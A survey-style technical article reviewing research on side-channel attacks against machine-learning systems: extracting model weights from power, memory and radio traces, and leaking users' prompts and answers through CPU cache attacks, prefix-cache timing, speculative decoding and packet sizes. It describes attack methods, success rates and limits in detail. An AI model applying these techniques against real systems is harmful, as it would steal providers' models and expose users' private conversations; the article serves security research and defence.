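Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight, but the changes are usually small, so an attacker who knows the original model has less to recover. *Decepticon* (Al Rafi, Feng and colleagues, 2023) studied 70 public pre-trained models and 170 fine-tuned ones. About 99% of weights kept their sign, and most moved by less than 0.01. In one example, a weight changes from 0.018 to 0.01908. The two values have the same sign, exponent and first few bits after the exponent, so an attacker who knows the original needs only two more bits to get within 0.001 of the new value.

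The researchers calculated that an attacker could skip reading 85% of the bits. A copy of BERT-large built this way gave the same answer as the original on 94% of 10,570 questions. Their attacker reads the bits with *row hammer*, an active attack that disturbs memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows, so the result doesn't show that anyone could read the same bits from radio emissions or power draw.

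The similarity between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original's might also help a passive attacker, though this is an untested inference. For a weight near 0.018, only 33 numbers in Llama's 16-bit format lie within 0.002. Eight such weights have about $2^{40}$ combinations, which the attacker could test with ordinary prompts, without holding any input fixed. But only about half the weights in a fine-tuned model stay that close to the original, and allowing changes of up to 0.01 raises the search to more than $2^{60}$ combinations. The remaining candidates would also be close together, which makes them the hardest to tell apart.

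### Perfect measurements are not enough

Better equipment alone may not solve these problems. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, simulated an attacker with no noise at all, who reads the exact Hamming weight or Hamming distance at every step. Fewer than ten traces are enough for such an attacker to recover a key from AES, the standard encryption algorithm. Neural networks took thousands, even when the copy only had to match the original's accuracy:

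| Network | Layers | Weights | Noise-free traces for an equally accurate copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | more than 200,000 |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have almost the same number of weights, so a network's depth seems to matter more than its size. The ResNet-18 attack used 200,000 traces and about 2,400 GPU-hours, cost over $5,000, and still failed in the second-to-last layer. Making an exact copy is even harder, and 150,000 perfect traces did not recover every weight of the smallest network.

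One cause is rounding. A 16-bit floating-point number keeps only about three decimal digits, and the gaps between neighbouring numbers widen as the numbers grow. The gap is about 0.00006 near 0.1 and about 0.008 near 8. Suppose the running sum is 8 and the next input is 1. Adding a weight of 0.1 gives 8.1016 after rounding, and so does adding any of about 127 neighbouring weights. All of them put the same bits in the register, so the attacker cannot distinguish them by measuring that sum and has to find other inputs for which the results differ.

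Qaiss and colleagues call these cases collisions. In their small network, the right weight and its closest rival collided on about half the inputs by the second weight of a kernel. The rate approached 100% late in long kernels because the running sum had grown large. The Hamming distance separated candidates better than the Hamming weight, and copying the small network with it took 5,000 traces instead of 20,000.

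The other cause is that the data becomes less varied deeper in the network. CPA tells candidate weights apart by how their results change with the input, and each layer of an image classifier discards some of the differences between images. In the extreme case, an input is always zero, so its weight never affects the result and no trace can reveal it. In VGG-11, approximately recovering the second layer took 500 traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. *BarraCUDA* had predicted that deeper layers would not need more traces.

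That prediction came from experiments with random weights and random inputs, which behave differently from a trained network processing real images. When Qaiss and colleagues filled their small network with random weights, its data either overflowed or shrank towards zero, and recovery failed completely from the fourth or fifth layer onwards. In the trained network, real images worked much better than random inputs because the data stayed varied for longer. A convolutional kernel also processes many parts of an image, so for each weight they could pick the part where the inputs varied most. Without this choice, the attack on VGG-11 failed even with 40,000 traces.

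An approximate copy is easier to recover than an exact one because small errors tend to disappear. ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so a wrong weight that makes a negative number slightly more negative doesn't change the result. Rounding removes other errors. With 5,000 traces, the copy of the small network matched the original's 84.45% accuracy on a standard set of small images. Images designed to fool the copy fooled the original as often as images designed using the original's own weights.

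Noise makes recovering weights much harder. To find a realistic noise level, Qaiss and colleagues simulated *BarraCUDA*'s experiment. They used 12.24 million traces and random weights, and gave the attacker the true values of earlier weights at each step, as they say *BarraCUDA* did. They adjusted the noise until the results resembled *BarraCUDA*'s, with 86% of the 864 weights in the first layer and 76% of the 288 in the second exactly right. (The two layers have 1,152 weights in total, so it's unclear how *BarraCUDA* counted 9,564 parameters.) Then they switched to a trained network and real images, and made the attacker rely on its own earlier guesses. With the same noise and number of traces, the attacker got 34% of the weights in the first layer exactly right, and under 2% in the second.

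The noise estimate comes from one board and one way of predicting its signal, so Kraken's whole-warp prediction should do better. However, Kraken was tested only on the first layer, where neither cause has much effect yet.

### One exact weight on a slow chip

*Guess My Weight* (Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in the right conditions, an attacker can recover a single weight from very few traces. The attack recovered a 32-bit weight exactly, with 99% success from 171 traces and 100% from 263. The target was an Arm Cortex-M4, a simple microcontroller, running a network with only 67 weights.

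The attackers used profiling instead of plain CPA. They recorded 50,000 traces on a board whose weights they knew and built a template of the signal for each Hamming weight of the product. They then compared the victim's traces with these templates. Trying every 32-bit number would have taken too long, so they searched values from −2 to 2 in coarse steps, refined the six best results, and finally tested individual numbers near the best one.

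For a weight of 1.43, the strongest wrong candidates included 0.715 and 0.3575, a half and a quarter of it, rather than the values closest to it. Halving a floating-point number changes only its exponent, so most of the bits in the product stay the same. In one sequence of traces, the attack kept returning the weight divided by 256 until it had processed 446 traces.

Several things made this target easy. It was the first weight in the first layer, so its contribution could not be lost to rounding when added to an earlier sum. The attacker chose the weight's input directly. The chip did each multiplication in software, as a series of simple steps, and ran at 7.37 MHz, about 350 times slower than the RTX 4090. The researchers profiled and attacked the same physical board. They leave deeper layers and other devices to future work.

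### What carries over to transformers

The rounding problem should be smaller for some transformers. Qaiss and colleagues simulated chips that do all their arithmetic in 16 bits. When Llama 3.2 1B ran on the RTX 4090, according to Horvath and colleagues, the chip multiplied 16-bit numbers but added the products in 32 bits. Llama's 16-bit format has eight significant binary digits, so a product has at most 16, and a 32-bit sum has room for 24. The multiplication therefore loses nothing. Neighbouring candidates would give the same sum only if the running sum were roughly 100,000 times as large as the product. (This is an inference from the number formats, and no one has repeated the simulation with them.)

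Models that use integers avoid this kind of rounding, and Qaiss and colleagues leave them as an open question. A 4-bit weight has 16 possible values, so four of them added together have 65,536 possible combinations, about as many as a single 16-bit weight has values. The attacker would also need the scaling factors that turn these integers back into the original weights. Horvath and colleagues add that the software usually sets each scale by the largest weight in a block, so an attacker knows in advance that one of the block's weights has the extreme value.

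Depth is likely to be a bigger obstacle. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 blocks, each with four rounds of weight multiplications that must run in sequence. That makes 64 rounds, compared with 21 layers in ResNet-18. To know the inputs to one round, the attacker needs good copies of all the weights before it. Qaiss and colleagues think their methods are unlikely to scale to large language models. However, they didn't simulate a transformer, and data may not lose its variety as quickly in a model that must produce varied text as in an image classifier. Transformers also add each block's input back to its output, which could help preserve the variety, although ResNet-18 has similar shortcuts and was the hardest network to recover in the study.

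Transformers do give an attacker more repeated uses of each weight. Every token in a prompt passes through the same weights, so a 1,000-token prompt uses each weight in a projection matrix 1,000 times in one run. Horvath and colleagues note that their higher-order method could combine these uses, but they tested it only on the convolutional network.

A thief may also not need the original weights, because different weights can produce exactly the same attention. Take a head in which queries and keys are single numbers, with a query weight of 2 and a key weight of 3. Its score for inputs $x$ and $y$ is $2x \times 3y = 6xy$. Weights of 1 and 6 give the same score for every input. The same trade works for full matrices, since the attention score uses only their product:

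$$(W_Q M)(W_K M^{-\top})^{\top} = W_Q W_K^{\top}$$

for any invertible matrix $M$.

Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026) report in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multi-Head Softmax Attention Models* that when attention has several heads, an attacker who sees only a model's numerical outputs can't determine a unique set of weights, however many inputs they try. The researchers instead recover one standard version that behaves like the original. Without using a side channel, they matched the standard version's weights to within $2^{-51}$ on a very small attention model with 6 heads and tokens of 8 numbers each. A physical attacker might be able to tell equivalent sets of weights apart, because the bits that flip in the registers depend on the actual queries and keys, not only on the scores they produce.

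## Do prompts and answers leak from the machine that runs the model?

Text has proved easier to steal than weights. Researchers have recovered most of what language models wrote on local machines, and much of what users typed, usually with an ordinary program on the same computer. These attackers don't have to infer numbers from arithmetic, because the memory addresses that the software reads depend on the text. (Text can also leak through a KV cache that several users share, or through the choice of experts in a mixture-of-experts model, but those leaks have other causes.)

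### One row for each token

The embedding table stores its rows one after another, so a row's position follows from the token's number in the vocabulary:

$$\text{address} = \text{start of table} + \text{token number} \times \text{row size}$$

Each row of the table in Llama 3.2 1B is 4,096 bytes long, so the row for token 1,000 starts 4,096,000 bytes into the table. If a model is public, anyone can download its file, which contains the table and shows where it starts and how long its rows are, so only the choice of row is secret.

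Adiletta and Sunar (2025), in *Spill The Beans*, and Gao and colleagues use Flush+Reload to reveal that choice. The attack needs shared memory, which is usually already available. Most programs for running local models map the model file directly into memory instead of copying it, and the operating system keeps a single physical copy that all programs opening the file share. The attacker's program only has to open the same file to monitor the rows.

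Because the model feeds output tokens back in as input, it repeats the lookup for every token of the answer except the last. The order of the readings gives the order of the tokens.

### Repairing missed and false readings

Gao and colleagues tested this on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i9-13900K processor and an RTX 3060 graphics card. The victim ran one of five public models, each with roughly 3 to 10 billion weights, in llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on personal computers.

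The researchers' first attempt failed because modern processors load data they predict a program will need, and these predictions brought nearly every watched row into the cache. The attack recorded about 5.6 million false readings a second until the researchers worked around the prediction. Even then, some readings were false and others were missing.

Tokens come at fairly regular intervals, which helps the attacker find these errors. Suppose the model produces a token every 10 milliseconds, and the attacker records tokens at 0, 10, 30, 34 and 40 milliseconds. The long gap after 10 suggests the attack missed a token at 20. The reading at 34 comes too early, so it is probably false.

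The researchers trained a language model to make these corrections. It receives each recorded token with the time since the previous one, fills the gaps with words that fit the context, and removes tokens that arrive at the wrong time. They made the training data from ordinary text by giving the tokens regular timestamps, deleting some at random and inserting others, so the attacker does not need to record the victim's machine in advance.

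Prompts are harder to recover than answers because prefill looks up many tokens at once, which scrambles their order. Twenty different tokens can be arranged in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. A second language model puts them in a plausible order, using the recovered answer as a guide, since answers often repeat part of the question.

| Average over the five models | Answers | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity by character | 94.8% | 82.7% |
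| Similarity in meaning | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| Cases the researchers counted as successful | 99.1% | 99.9% |

The first row is based on edit distance. The second row uses a language model to turn both texts into vectors, then measures how closely the vectors point in the same direction. The researchers counted a case as successful if this second score was above 77%, a threshold they took from a survey of 100 people.

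That threshold is easy to pass for prompts. When the researchers rebuilt prompts from the recovered answers alone, without any cache readings of the prompt, 95.8% still counted as successful. The readings mattered more for the exact wording, raising character similarity from 55.2% to 76.2% in this test. For long prompts of about 180 to 210 tokens, character similarity was only 32% to 34%, although the score for meaning stayed above 92%. An attacker would learn the topic of such a prompt and many of its words, but couldn't rely on the reconstructed sentences.

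### Watching a few tokens on a shared server

Adiletta and Sunar considered a shared server where an employee or another customer might spy on the victim. They also attacked llama.cpp, on an Intel server processor with an NVIDIA 2070S graphics card. Their program could not watch the whole vocabulary. A read from main memory took about 370 processor cycles in their test, so reading 128,000 rows one at a time would take around 12 milliseconds at 4 GHz (a rough calculation from their figure), and a row can drop out of the cache before the program returns to it. Gao and colleagues divided the scan among several threads, which may partly explain how they could watch every row.

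With Llama 3.1 8B answering questions from the website Quora, the attack worked best when it watched 150 to 250 tokens. It then detected up to 40% of the tokens in an answer the first time the answer appeared. But the researchers chose to watch the most common words in film scripts, such as "and" and "the", so the attack would mostly miss names, illnesses and sums of money. The attacker therefore probably learns much less than 40% of what matters. The researchers suggest that a language model could fill in the missing words, but they did not try it.

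The attack did better on API keys, the random strings that programs use to identify themselves to online services. The test keys contained only digits and the letters a to f, so relatively few tokens could appear in them. An attacker watching 200 tokens recovered 80% of a key in one exchange between the user and the model. Recovering the whole key took 18 exchanges, or 9 if the attacker watched 400 tokens. A language model can't guess the missing part of a random key, so the attacker has to wait for the key to appear again.

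### If the embedding table is in GPU memory

A separate graphics card (GPU) has its own memory and caches, which a program on the CPU can't probe in this way, so the attack fails if the embedding lookup happens there. Gao and colleagues tested ten programs for running language models. All ten leaked when the model ran on the CPU. When it ran on the GPU, nine still leaked because they left the lookup on the CPU by default. The exception was Hugging Face's Transformers library, which did the lookup on the GPU.

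Researchers disagree about how often the embedding table stays on the GPU when the whole model fits there. Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026) write in *Detokenization Leaks* that it usually does. Gao and colleagues found that most of the programs they tested keep it on the CPU by default, so a user would have to check their own version and settings. Adiletta and Sunar suspect that their attack worked because NVIDIA's software keeps matching copies of data in CPU and GPU memory. Gao and colleagues found that llama.cpp does the lookup on the CPU, which would be a simpler explanation, but neither study tested it.

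The leak can persist when the GPU does the lookup, if the CPU and GPU share a cache. *SLAC* demonstrates this on an Apple M1, where a program on the CPU used Prime+Probe to see which part of the shared cache the lookup had filled. This identified only a group of tokens, not the exact one. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, the 32,000 tokens fall into 128 distinguishable groups of about 250 each.

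During decoding, the attack found the right group at least 98.8% of the time. The researchers then used their own copy of the victim's model to choose the most likely token in the group given the text so far. To keep the task manageable, they considered only the 3,000 most common tokens. The attack recovered 71% to 79% of output tokens for TinyLlama and 79% to 89% for GPT-2 Medium, which has more groups. Errors build up because a wrong token makes the next guess worse.

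The evidence on prompts is narrower. Each test prompt contained exactly one item from a list the attacker had, either 1,000 diseases or 100 stock-market codes, and the attack identified the right one 76% to 95% of the time. Longer prompts would probably defeat the attack. A prompt of 100 different tokens would touch about 54% of TinyLlama's 128 groups if they were spread evenly. A four-token disease name that was not in the prompt would then match by chance about 9% of the time, leaving the attacker with around 90 wrong diseases out of 1,000. Phones also combine a CPU and a GPU on one chip, but none of the studies discussed here tested one.

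Weiss and colleagues target *detokenization* instead of the embedding table. A language model outputs token numbers, and software converts each number into text by looking it up in another table. That table is on the CPU even when the whole model is on the GPU.

The attacker's program uses Flush+Reload on the detokenizer's shared code to learn when a lookup is about to happen, then Prime+Probe to see which part of the processor core's smallest cache the lookup touches. This attack is harder to carry out than the one by Gao and colleagues for two reasons. The attacker's program has to run on the same physical core as the detokenizer, which is possible only on processors that run two threads per core. The attacker also has to send the model requests beforehand to learn which cache pattern belongs to which token, and repeat this whenever the model's program restarts. About 250 requests asking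 the model to repeat chosen words were enough for this step, and took around six minutes.

The signal is very weak. A classifier that tried to name the token from one reading was right less than 1% of the time. The researchers therefore sorted tokens with similar patterns into 64 groups and trained a language model to translate sequences of groups into sentences. In both this study and *SLAC*, models with more tokens per group were harder to read:

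| Study | Victim model | Tokens per group | Text recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SLAC* | GPT-2 Medium | about 200 | 79–89% of tokens |
| *SLAC* | TinyLlama | 250 | 71–79% of tokens |
| Weiss and colleagues | Phi-3-mini | about 500 | 84–87% of answers |
| Weiss and colleagues | Llama 3 | about 2,000 | 57–75% of answers |

The last column uses different measures, so the two studies can't be compared directly. Weiss and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to judge whether each recovered answer meant the same as the original. The figures in the table are for general conversations. The model's judgments could be lenient, such as when it accepted a reconstruction that turned a sentence about fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome into one about cyanobacteria and fungi.

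Most of these tests also matched cache readings of single tokens to existing texts, rather than recording a model while it generated text. In a live test on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent running Phi-3-mini, the judge accepted 30% of recovered openings, compared with 62% in the corresponding laboratory test. The method recovers the model's output but not the prompt.

### Radio emission from a Raspberry Pi

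The attack by Alhalawani and colleagues needs only a probe held against the board, with no program on the victim's machine. They attacked a Raspberry Pi 5 running Llama 3.2 1B with 4-bit quantisation in llama.cpp, entirely on the CPU. They used a leak from the final multiplication, which scores every token by multiplying the model's last vector by the vocabulary table. The strength of the radio signal the probe picks up varies with the 2,048 numbers in that vector.

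The researchers first tried to recognise 50 words connected with health and privacy. They recorded 2,415 traces of each word, turned the traces into images showing how strong each frequency was over time, and trained an image-recognition network on them. It named the right word 97.2% of the time, against 2% for random guessing. With 250 training traces per word, it was still 89% accurate. Networks given the raw traces instead scored 5% to 7%.

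A list of 50 words is of little use against ordinary text, so the researchers then trained a network to estimate the 2,048 numbers. Multiplying the estimate by the public table gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The right token came first 94.3% of the time for the 50 training words. For 25 words the network had never seen, the best training method ranked the right token in the top 100 in 67% of traces, but never in the top five. An attacker might be able to pick it out using the surrounding text, as *SLAC* does, but the researchers did not try this.

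The third attack tried to recover the prompt. The final vector depends on all the text the model has processed, so the researchers trained another network to turn the vector back into a prompt. This training needed no radio recordings because they could run the public model on about 2.7 million prompts and save the vectors. When given vectors estimated from radio traces, the network produced prompts with an average similarity in meaning of 0.82 to the originals, where 1 is a perfect match. In 88.7% of 1,024 tests, the recovered prompt contained the secret word.

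This test is weak evidence that prompts leak in general, because every prompt asked the model to say "hello" followed by the secret word and nothing else. The secret word was therefore also the word the model was about to write, so finding it is nearly the same task as recognising the output token. The test doesn't show that an attacker could recover a private letter or a medical history from the vector.

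The fixed prompts also made the outputs easier to recover. They left the model almost no choice of word, whereas in ordinary writing it often gives several words a reasonable chance and the software picks one at random. Even a perfect copy of the vector would then show only which words were likely. (This follows from how sampling works, and the study doesn't test it.)

The recording conditions were also favourable. The researchers fixed the processor's speed and used an electrical signal from the board to mark the start of the final multiplication. They don't assume that a real attacker has this signal, and suggest finding the start by comparing the trace with known patterns, but their results rely on the signal. Training and test traces also came from the same collection, so the accuracy on another board or another day is unknown.

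Alhalawani and colleagues describe their attack as the first to recover a language model's output tokens from radio emission alone. It builds on ScaAR, a 2025 attack that reportedly uses a device's radio emission to extract users' inputs to neural networks on edge hardware, without depending on one particular implementation.

### Why images were harder to read

A convolutional network has no equivalent of the embedding lookup, because it reads every image in the same order. An attacker has to recover the image from the arithmetic instead, which is possible because the power that a multiplication draws depends partly on the pixel value.

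Mohammadi and colleagues describe several attacks of this kind on FPGAs, chips whose circuits the owner can reconfigure. One let an attacker reconstruct input images from power draw without knowing the network's weights. Another stole inputs from FPGAs in the cloud without physical access. A third used a generative network to reconstruct the image from the power signal, much as the attacks on text use a language model to reconstruct sentences from cache readings.

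An attacker recovering an image has to estimate every pixel from a faint signal, and even a small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 of them. Small errors may not matter much, because a grainy face can still be recognisable. An attacker recovering text who sees the exact row gets the whole token from one reading, with no arithmetic to undo. A misreading gives a different, possibly unrelated word, but the rest of the sentence often reveals the mistake.

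The Raspberry Pi attack is closer to image recovery because it also works from the arithmetic, has to estimate many numbers, and doesn't depend on where the embedding table is stored. It needs a probe and thousands of labelled traces, while Gao and colleagues needed only a program that could open the model file.

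## What leaks when many users share one language-model service?

Most people use large language models over the internet, on servers that handle many customers at once. An outsider without direct access to the chips or the model file can still learn other people's text, either through an account on the same service or by watching a victim's encrypted traffic.

These leaks come from software that speeds up text generation by skipping or rearranging work, and how much work it can skip depends on the text. Many chip-level leaks come from the arithmetic instead. The same software would leak on any brand of chip.

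### Prefix caching

In a decoder-only model, a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a server can reuse the keys and values of one prompt for another that begins with the same words. This is called *prefix caching*. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two users whose requests to an "IT expert" are identical except for the last word, because one asks how to install Windows and the other how to install Linux. The server has to compute only that last word for the second request. vLLM and SGLang, another program for serving language models, can do this automatically. The cache looks up entries by their tokens alone, not by user, which *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) identifies as the root of the leak.

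Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, estimated how much time prefix caching saves for a model with 7 billion weights on an NVIDIA A100. Each new prompt token takes about two operations per weight, and the chip can do 312 trillion operations a second:

$$t_{\text{miss}} = \frac{2 \times 7 \times 10^9}{312 \times 10^{12}} \approx 45 \text{ microseconds}$$

If the keys and values are already in memory, the chip only has to load them. This model has 32 blocks, each with a key and a value of 4,096 numbers per token, at 2 bytes per number. The memory delivers 1.5 trillion bytes a second:

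$$t_{\text{hit}} = \frac{2 \times 4{,}096 \times 32 \times 2}{1.5 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.35 \text{ microseconds}$$

A difference of 45 microseconds is too small to detect reliably in a single reply over the internet, but the time saved grows with the number of matching tokens. A match of 1,000 tokens saves about 45 milliseconds, and a match of 10,000 saves nearly half a second.

An attacker can use reply times to confirm a guess about what another user has submitted. Song and colleagues built a document-summarising application on DeepSeek's public interface and chose 200 documents, each roughly 12,000 to 24,000 tokens long. The victim uploaded half of them. The attacker then submitted all 200 and counted any reply that began within two seconds as a match. The attack was 89% accurate, with false alarms for 5% of documents. The attacker already has the documents and learns only that someone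 else is reading them. That could matter if a document concerns a merger that a law firm is quietly working on.

Many providers also report how many prompt tokens came from the cache, because they charge less for those, so the attacker may not need to time anything. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, used these counts in a test with two accounts of their own, which they call Alice and Bob. In their tests with OpenAI's models, the results were:

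| Request | Tokens read from cache | Reason for sending it |
|---|---|---|
| Alice sends a long random text | 0 | Puts the text in the cache |
| Bob sends the same text | 1,408 | Tests whether Bob can reach Alice's entry |
| Alice sends it again | 1,408 | Shows that caching works, in case Bob's count was 0 |
| Bob sends an unrelated text | 0 | Shows that the service doesn't report cached tokens for everything |

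A real attacker would make only Bob's first request, using a text they suspect someone else has sent. For example, they could check whether supposedly leaked instructions for a commercial chatbot are genuine. A match shows that someone who shares the cache sent the text recently, but not who. Song and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic keep an unused entry for about five minutes.

Some applications also store whole answers and reuse them for questions with a similar meaning. A stored answer arrives in milliseconds instead of seconds. Song and colleagues tested this on a chatbot they built with GPTCache, an open-source program that stores answers this way, and looked for requests that linked a particular person to a particular illness. They found 81% of them with one attempt and 95% with five. But with five attempts they also wrongly flagged 15% of requests that named the same person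 with a different illness.

### Which services share their caches

Prefix caching leaks information between customers only if they share a cache. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. Each test compared 250 response times for prompts that should match a stored prompt with 250 for prompts that should not. They found caching at eight providers and sharing between unrelated customers at seven, including Microsoft Azure, Perplexity and OpenAI. At OpenAI, the sharing affected a model that turns text into vectors for search. OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared a cache only within one customer's organisation, as both companies had documented.

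Gu and colleagues told the providers about their findings before publishing, and at least five made changes, such as no longer sharing between organisations. OpenAI fixed its search model.

The audit also revealed part of a model's architecture. In an encoder, every token attends to all the others, so a different ending changes the keys and values of the beginning, and the server can't reuse them. OpenAI's embedding model, text-embedding-3-small, responded faster when only the beginning of a prompt matched an earlier one. If it is a transformer, it must therefore be decoder-only, a detail OpenAI had not disclosed.

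Separating customers' caches at the provider doesn't protect people who use a gateway. OpenRouter, for example, gives its users access to many companies' models through its own accounts, so a provider may treat all of them as one customer. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no cache sharing between accounts that used them directly, but all three shared caches through OpenRouter's default mode. Groq's responses reported cached tokens in every cross-account test, while OpenAI's did so in only 4.8%. Fireworks reported no counts in these tests, but its replies came 42 milliseconds sooner on average when 3,891 tokens matched. That saving is 11 microseconds per token, about a quarter of Song and colleagues' estimate for the A100, presumably because Fireworks uses faster hardware.

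The sharing stopped when users connected their own provider accounts to OpenRouter. OpenRouter acknowledged Fahey's report and asked to see his code, but did not reply after he gave it access.

In August 2026, Sun and colleagues still found cache sharing between accounts for 12 of 28 popular closed models on OpenRouter. One model showed none on the route they tested, 11 gave inconclusive results and four went untested. They also examined five open-source gateway programs, none of which gives each customer a separate provider account by default. A large gateway could hardly do so, because OpenAI separates caches by organisation and doesn't let customers create extra organisations themselves, and Anthropic limits an organisation to 100 workspaces. Providers could instead give each of a gateway's users a separate section of the cache, but *Mirage* (2026) points out that users would then lose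 the savings from shared prefixes.

### Reading a prompt one token at a time

An attacker who can recognise each extra matching token can guess a prompt one token at a time, as with a password checked letter by letter. Llama 3.2's vocabulary allows about 10⁵¹ possible texts of ten tokens, but guessing one token at a time takes at most about 1.3 million tries. Using a language model to predict likely next tokens reduces the number much further.

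Song and colleagues tried this on their own server, which ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B in SGLang on A100 GPUs. A single timing of one extra token identified 88% of matches and wrongly flagged 10% of non-matches. Ten timings improved this to 99% and 0.3%. The attacker needed an average of 5.6 guesses and 111 requests for each token recovered. Of the attempts on 200 secret prompts, the 100 most successful recovered only 11.6 tokens on average, and the longest recovered stretch was 81 tokens. Timing was accurate enough, but the prediction model often failed to suggest the right next token.

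Wu and colleagues used the order of the replies instead of their timing. SGLang can move requests with the longest cached match to the front of the queue, so the reply to a correct guess arrives before the replies to wrong ones. On a server running Llama 2 13B on an A100, they report a 95% success rate without prior knowledge of the prompt. An attacker who knew the application's template needed 60 requests to find a user's gender, age, weight and height. ByteDance acknowledged the leak, and SGLang's developers have been discussing fixes with both research groups.

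Commercial services are harder targets. Gu and colleagues could not reliably detect one extra token, and repeating the measurement doesn't help much because the attacker's own guess enters the cache the first time they send it. Sun and colleagues got around this by comparing each guess with a matching request that the victim's text could not affect. On one production service they recovered eight words in a row with 258 requests, but each word was one of only four options. With 2,048 options per word, the same method would have needed 98,370 requests. So attackers can confirm a text they already suspect, but researchers have not yet shown that attackers can read an arbitrary prompt from a commercial service.

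Traffic from other users also obscures the signal. In *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, Abu Bakar (2026) tested a live vLLM server running an 8-billion-weight model on one NVIDIA GB10 chip. With only the server's ordinary traffic, the cached request was faster than the uncached one in 79% of pairs. Adding two simulated users reduced this to 63%, where chance would give 50%. Adding more users made no clear further difference. Results from quiet laboratory servers therefore probably overstate what an attacker could achieve on a busy one.

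### Speculative decoding

With speculative decoding, the number of tokens produced per decode step varies. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which takes much less time than generating them one by one. The server keeps the drafted tokens before the first one the large model rejects, then adds the large model's own choice. If the small model drafts four tokens, the step produces three when the large model rejects the third, and one when it rejects the first.

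Speculative decoding and similar methods generate predictable text faster. Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, measured how long versions of GPT-4 took to produce 100 tokens in reply to easy requests, such as counting from 1 to 100, and harder ones, such as writing a program. The June 2023 version was equally fast on both, but the April 2024 version was twice as fast on the easy ones. OpenAI had not said which technique it used, but speculative decoding or a similar method would produce this pattern.

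Carlini and Nasr then tested whether someone watching the encrypted traffic could tell a request for the first 50 numbers from a request for 50 random numbers. Using the gaps between packets, they identified the right request 94.7% of the time for GPT-3.5. For Claude 3 Opus, they were right only 60% of the time at first, because its server sometimes put several tokens in one packet, which blurred the timing. But each token travelled in its own wrapper of about 150 bytes, so they could work out the number of tokens from the packet's size. After correcting for this, they identified every Claude request correctly.

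Realistic conversations were harder to classify. On the ChatGPT website, Carlini and Nasr could tell medical questions from programming questions about 80% of the time, and about half the time they could identify which of ten languages the answer was in. An attack on GPT-3.5 worked for several weeks and then did no better than random guessing, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model. Carlini and Nasr reported the leak to OpenAI in January 2024 and to Anthropic that April.

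Network delays make timing unreliable, so Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, relied on packet sizes, which delays don't change. If the server sends all the tokens from one step together, a larger packet usually means more of the draft was right. They recorded the sequence of packet sizes for 50 medical questions, up to 30 times each, and trained a classifier to recognise which question a new recording came from. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

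| Method | Source of the draft | Accuracy at temperature 0.3 | Accuracy at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST | Similar passages in a store of existing text | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | A smaller model | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | Word sequences the model has generated before | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | The large model's own internal vectors | 77.6% | 24% |

The *temperature* sets how randomly the software chooses tokens. At higher temperatures, the model words its answer differently each time, so recordings of the same question match less well. The first three methods ran on the researchers' own GPUs, an RTX 4090 and an A100, with models of 1 to 7 billion weights. EAGLE ran on a remote vLLM server.

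These results are for an attacker who has already recorded the exact question. When Wei and colleagues trained the classifier on similar questions instead, it identified the right disease or symptom only 20% to 40% of the time. The risk is therefore greatest for a chatbot that handles a short list of standard questions.

Later work also looks at attacks that slow the service down. *Speedbumps* (2026) studies prompts that make the drafts fail more often, so the service does more work for the same answer.

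### Streaming and packet sizes

Chatbots usually *stream* their answers, sending words as the model produces them, and encryption doesn't hide the length of each packet. Suppose a service sends each token in its own packet and the answer begins "You have a rash". After subtracting the fixed overhead, an eavesdropper sees lengths of 3, 5, 2 and 5 characters, counting the spaces before words. The eavesdropper can rule out "You need a nurse", because its last length would be 6, but not "You need a rest", which has the same four lengths.

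*What Was Your Prompt?* (2024) introduced this attack on AI assistants. The attack uses a language model to turn a sequence of token lengths into plausible sentences. This works because most combinations of words that fit the lengths make no sense. According to Wei and colleagues, it reconstructs about 27% of answers. Carlini and Nasr wrote later in 2024 that all of these services had fixed the leak, and *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) reports that major providers now send several tokens together or add padding to hide their lengths.

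Neither measure removes the leak completely. If a service pads every token to the same length but sends each speculative step as one packet, the packet size still reveals the number of tokens. In this case, Wei and colleagues still identified the question more than half the time. *NetEcho* (2025) describes how an eavesdropper can estimate the number of tokens in a packet even when a service groups tokens, because the gaps between steps are fairly regular.

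An eavesdropper who only wants to know the topic of a conversation needs less detail. In Whisper Leak, McDonald and Bar Or tested 28 commercial models with 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the packets in the answers, then tested them on wordings they had not seen. For 17 of the models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a measure that combines the share of their alarms that are correct with the share of target conversations they find. They scored 82% to 84% on Google's Gemini models and 71% to 78% on Amazon's Nova models, possibly because those services group more tokens together.

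McDonald and Bar Or also project that if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned money laundering, then for 17 models an eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of those conversations with no false alarms. But the test included at most 11,716 unrelated questions, so even if none set off an alarm, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about one in 3,900. At that rate, 10,000 ordinary conversations would produce two or three false alarms, and most alarms could be false. The study also covers only one topic, so it's unclear how well an eavesdropper could pick out others.

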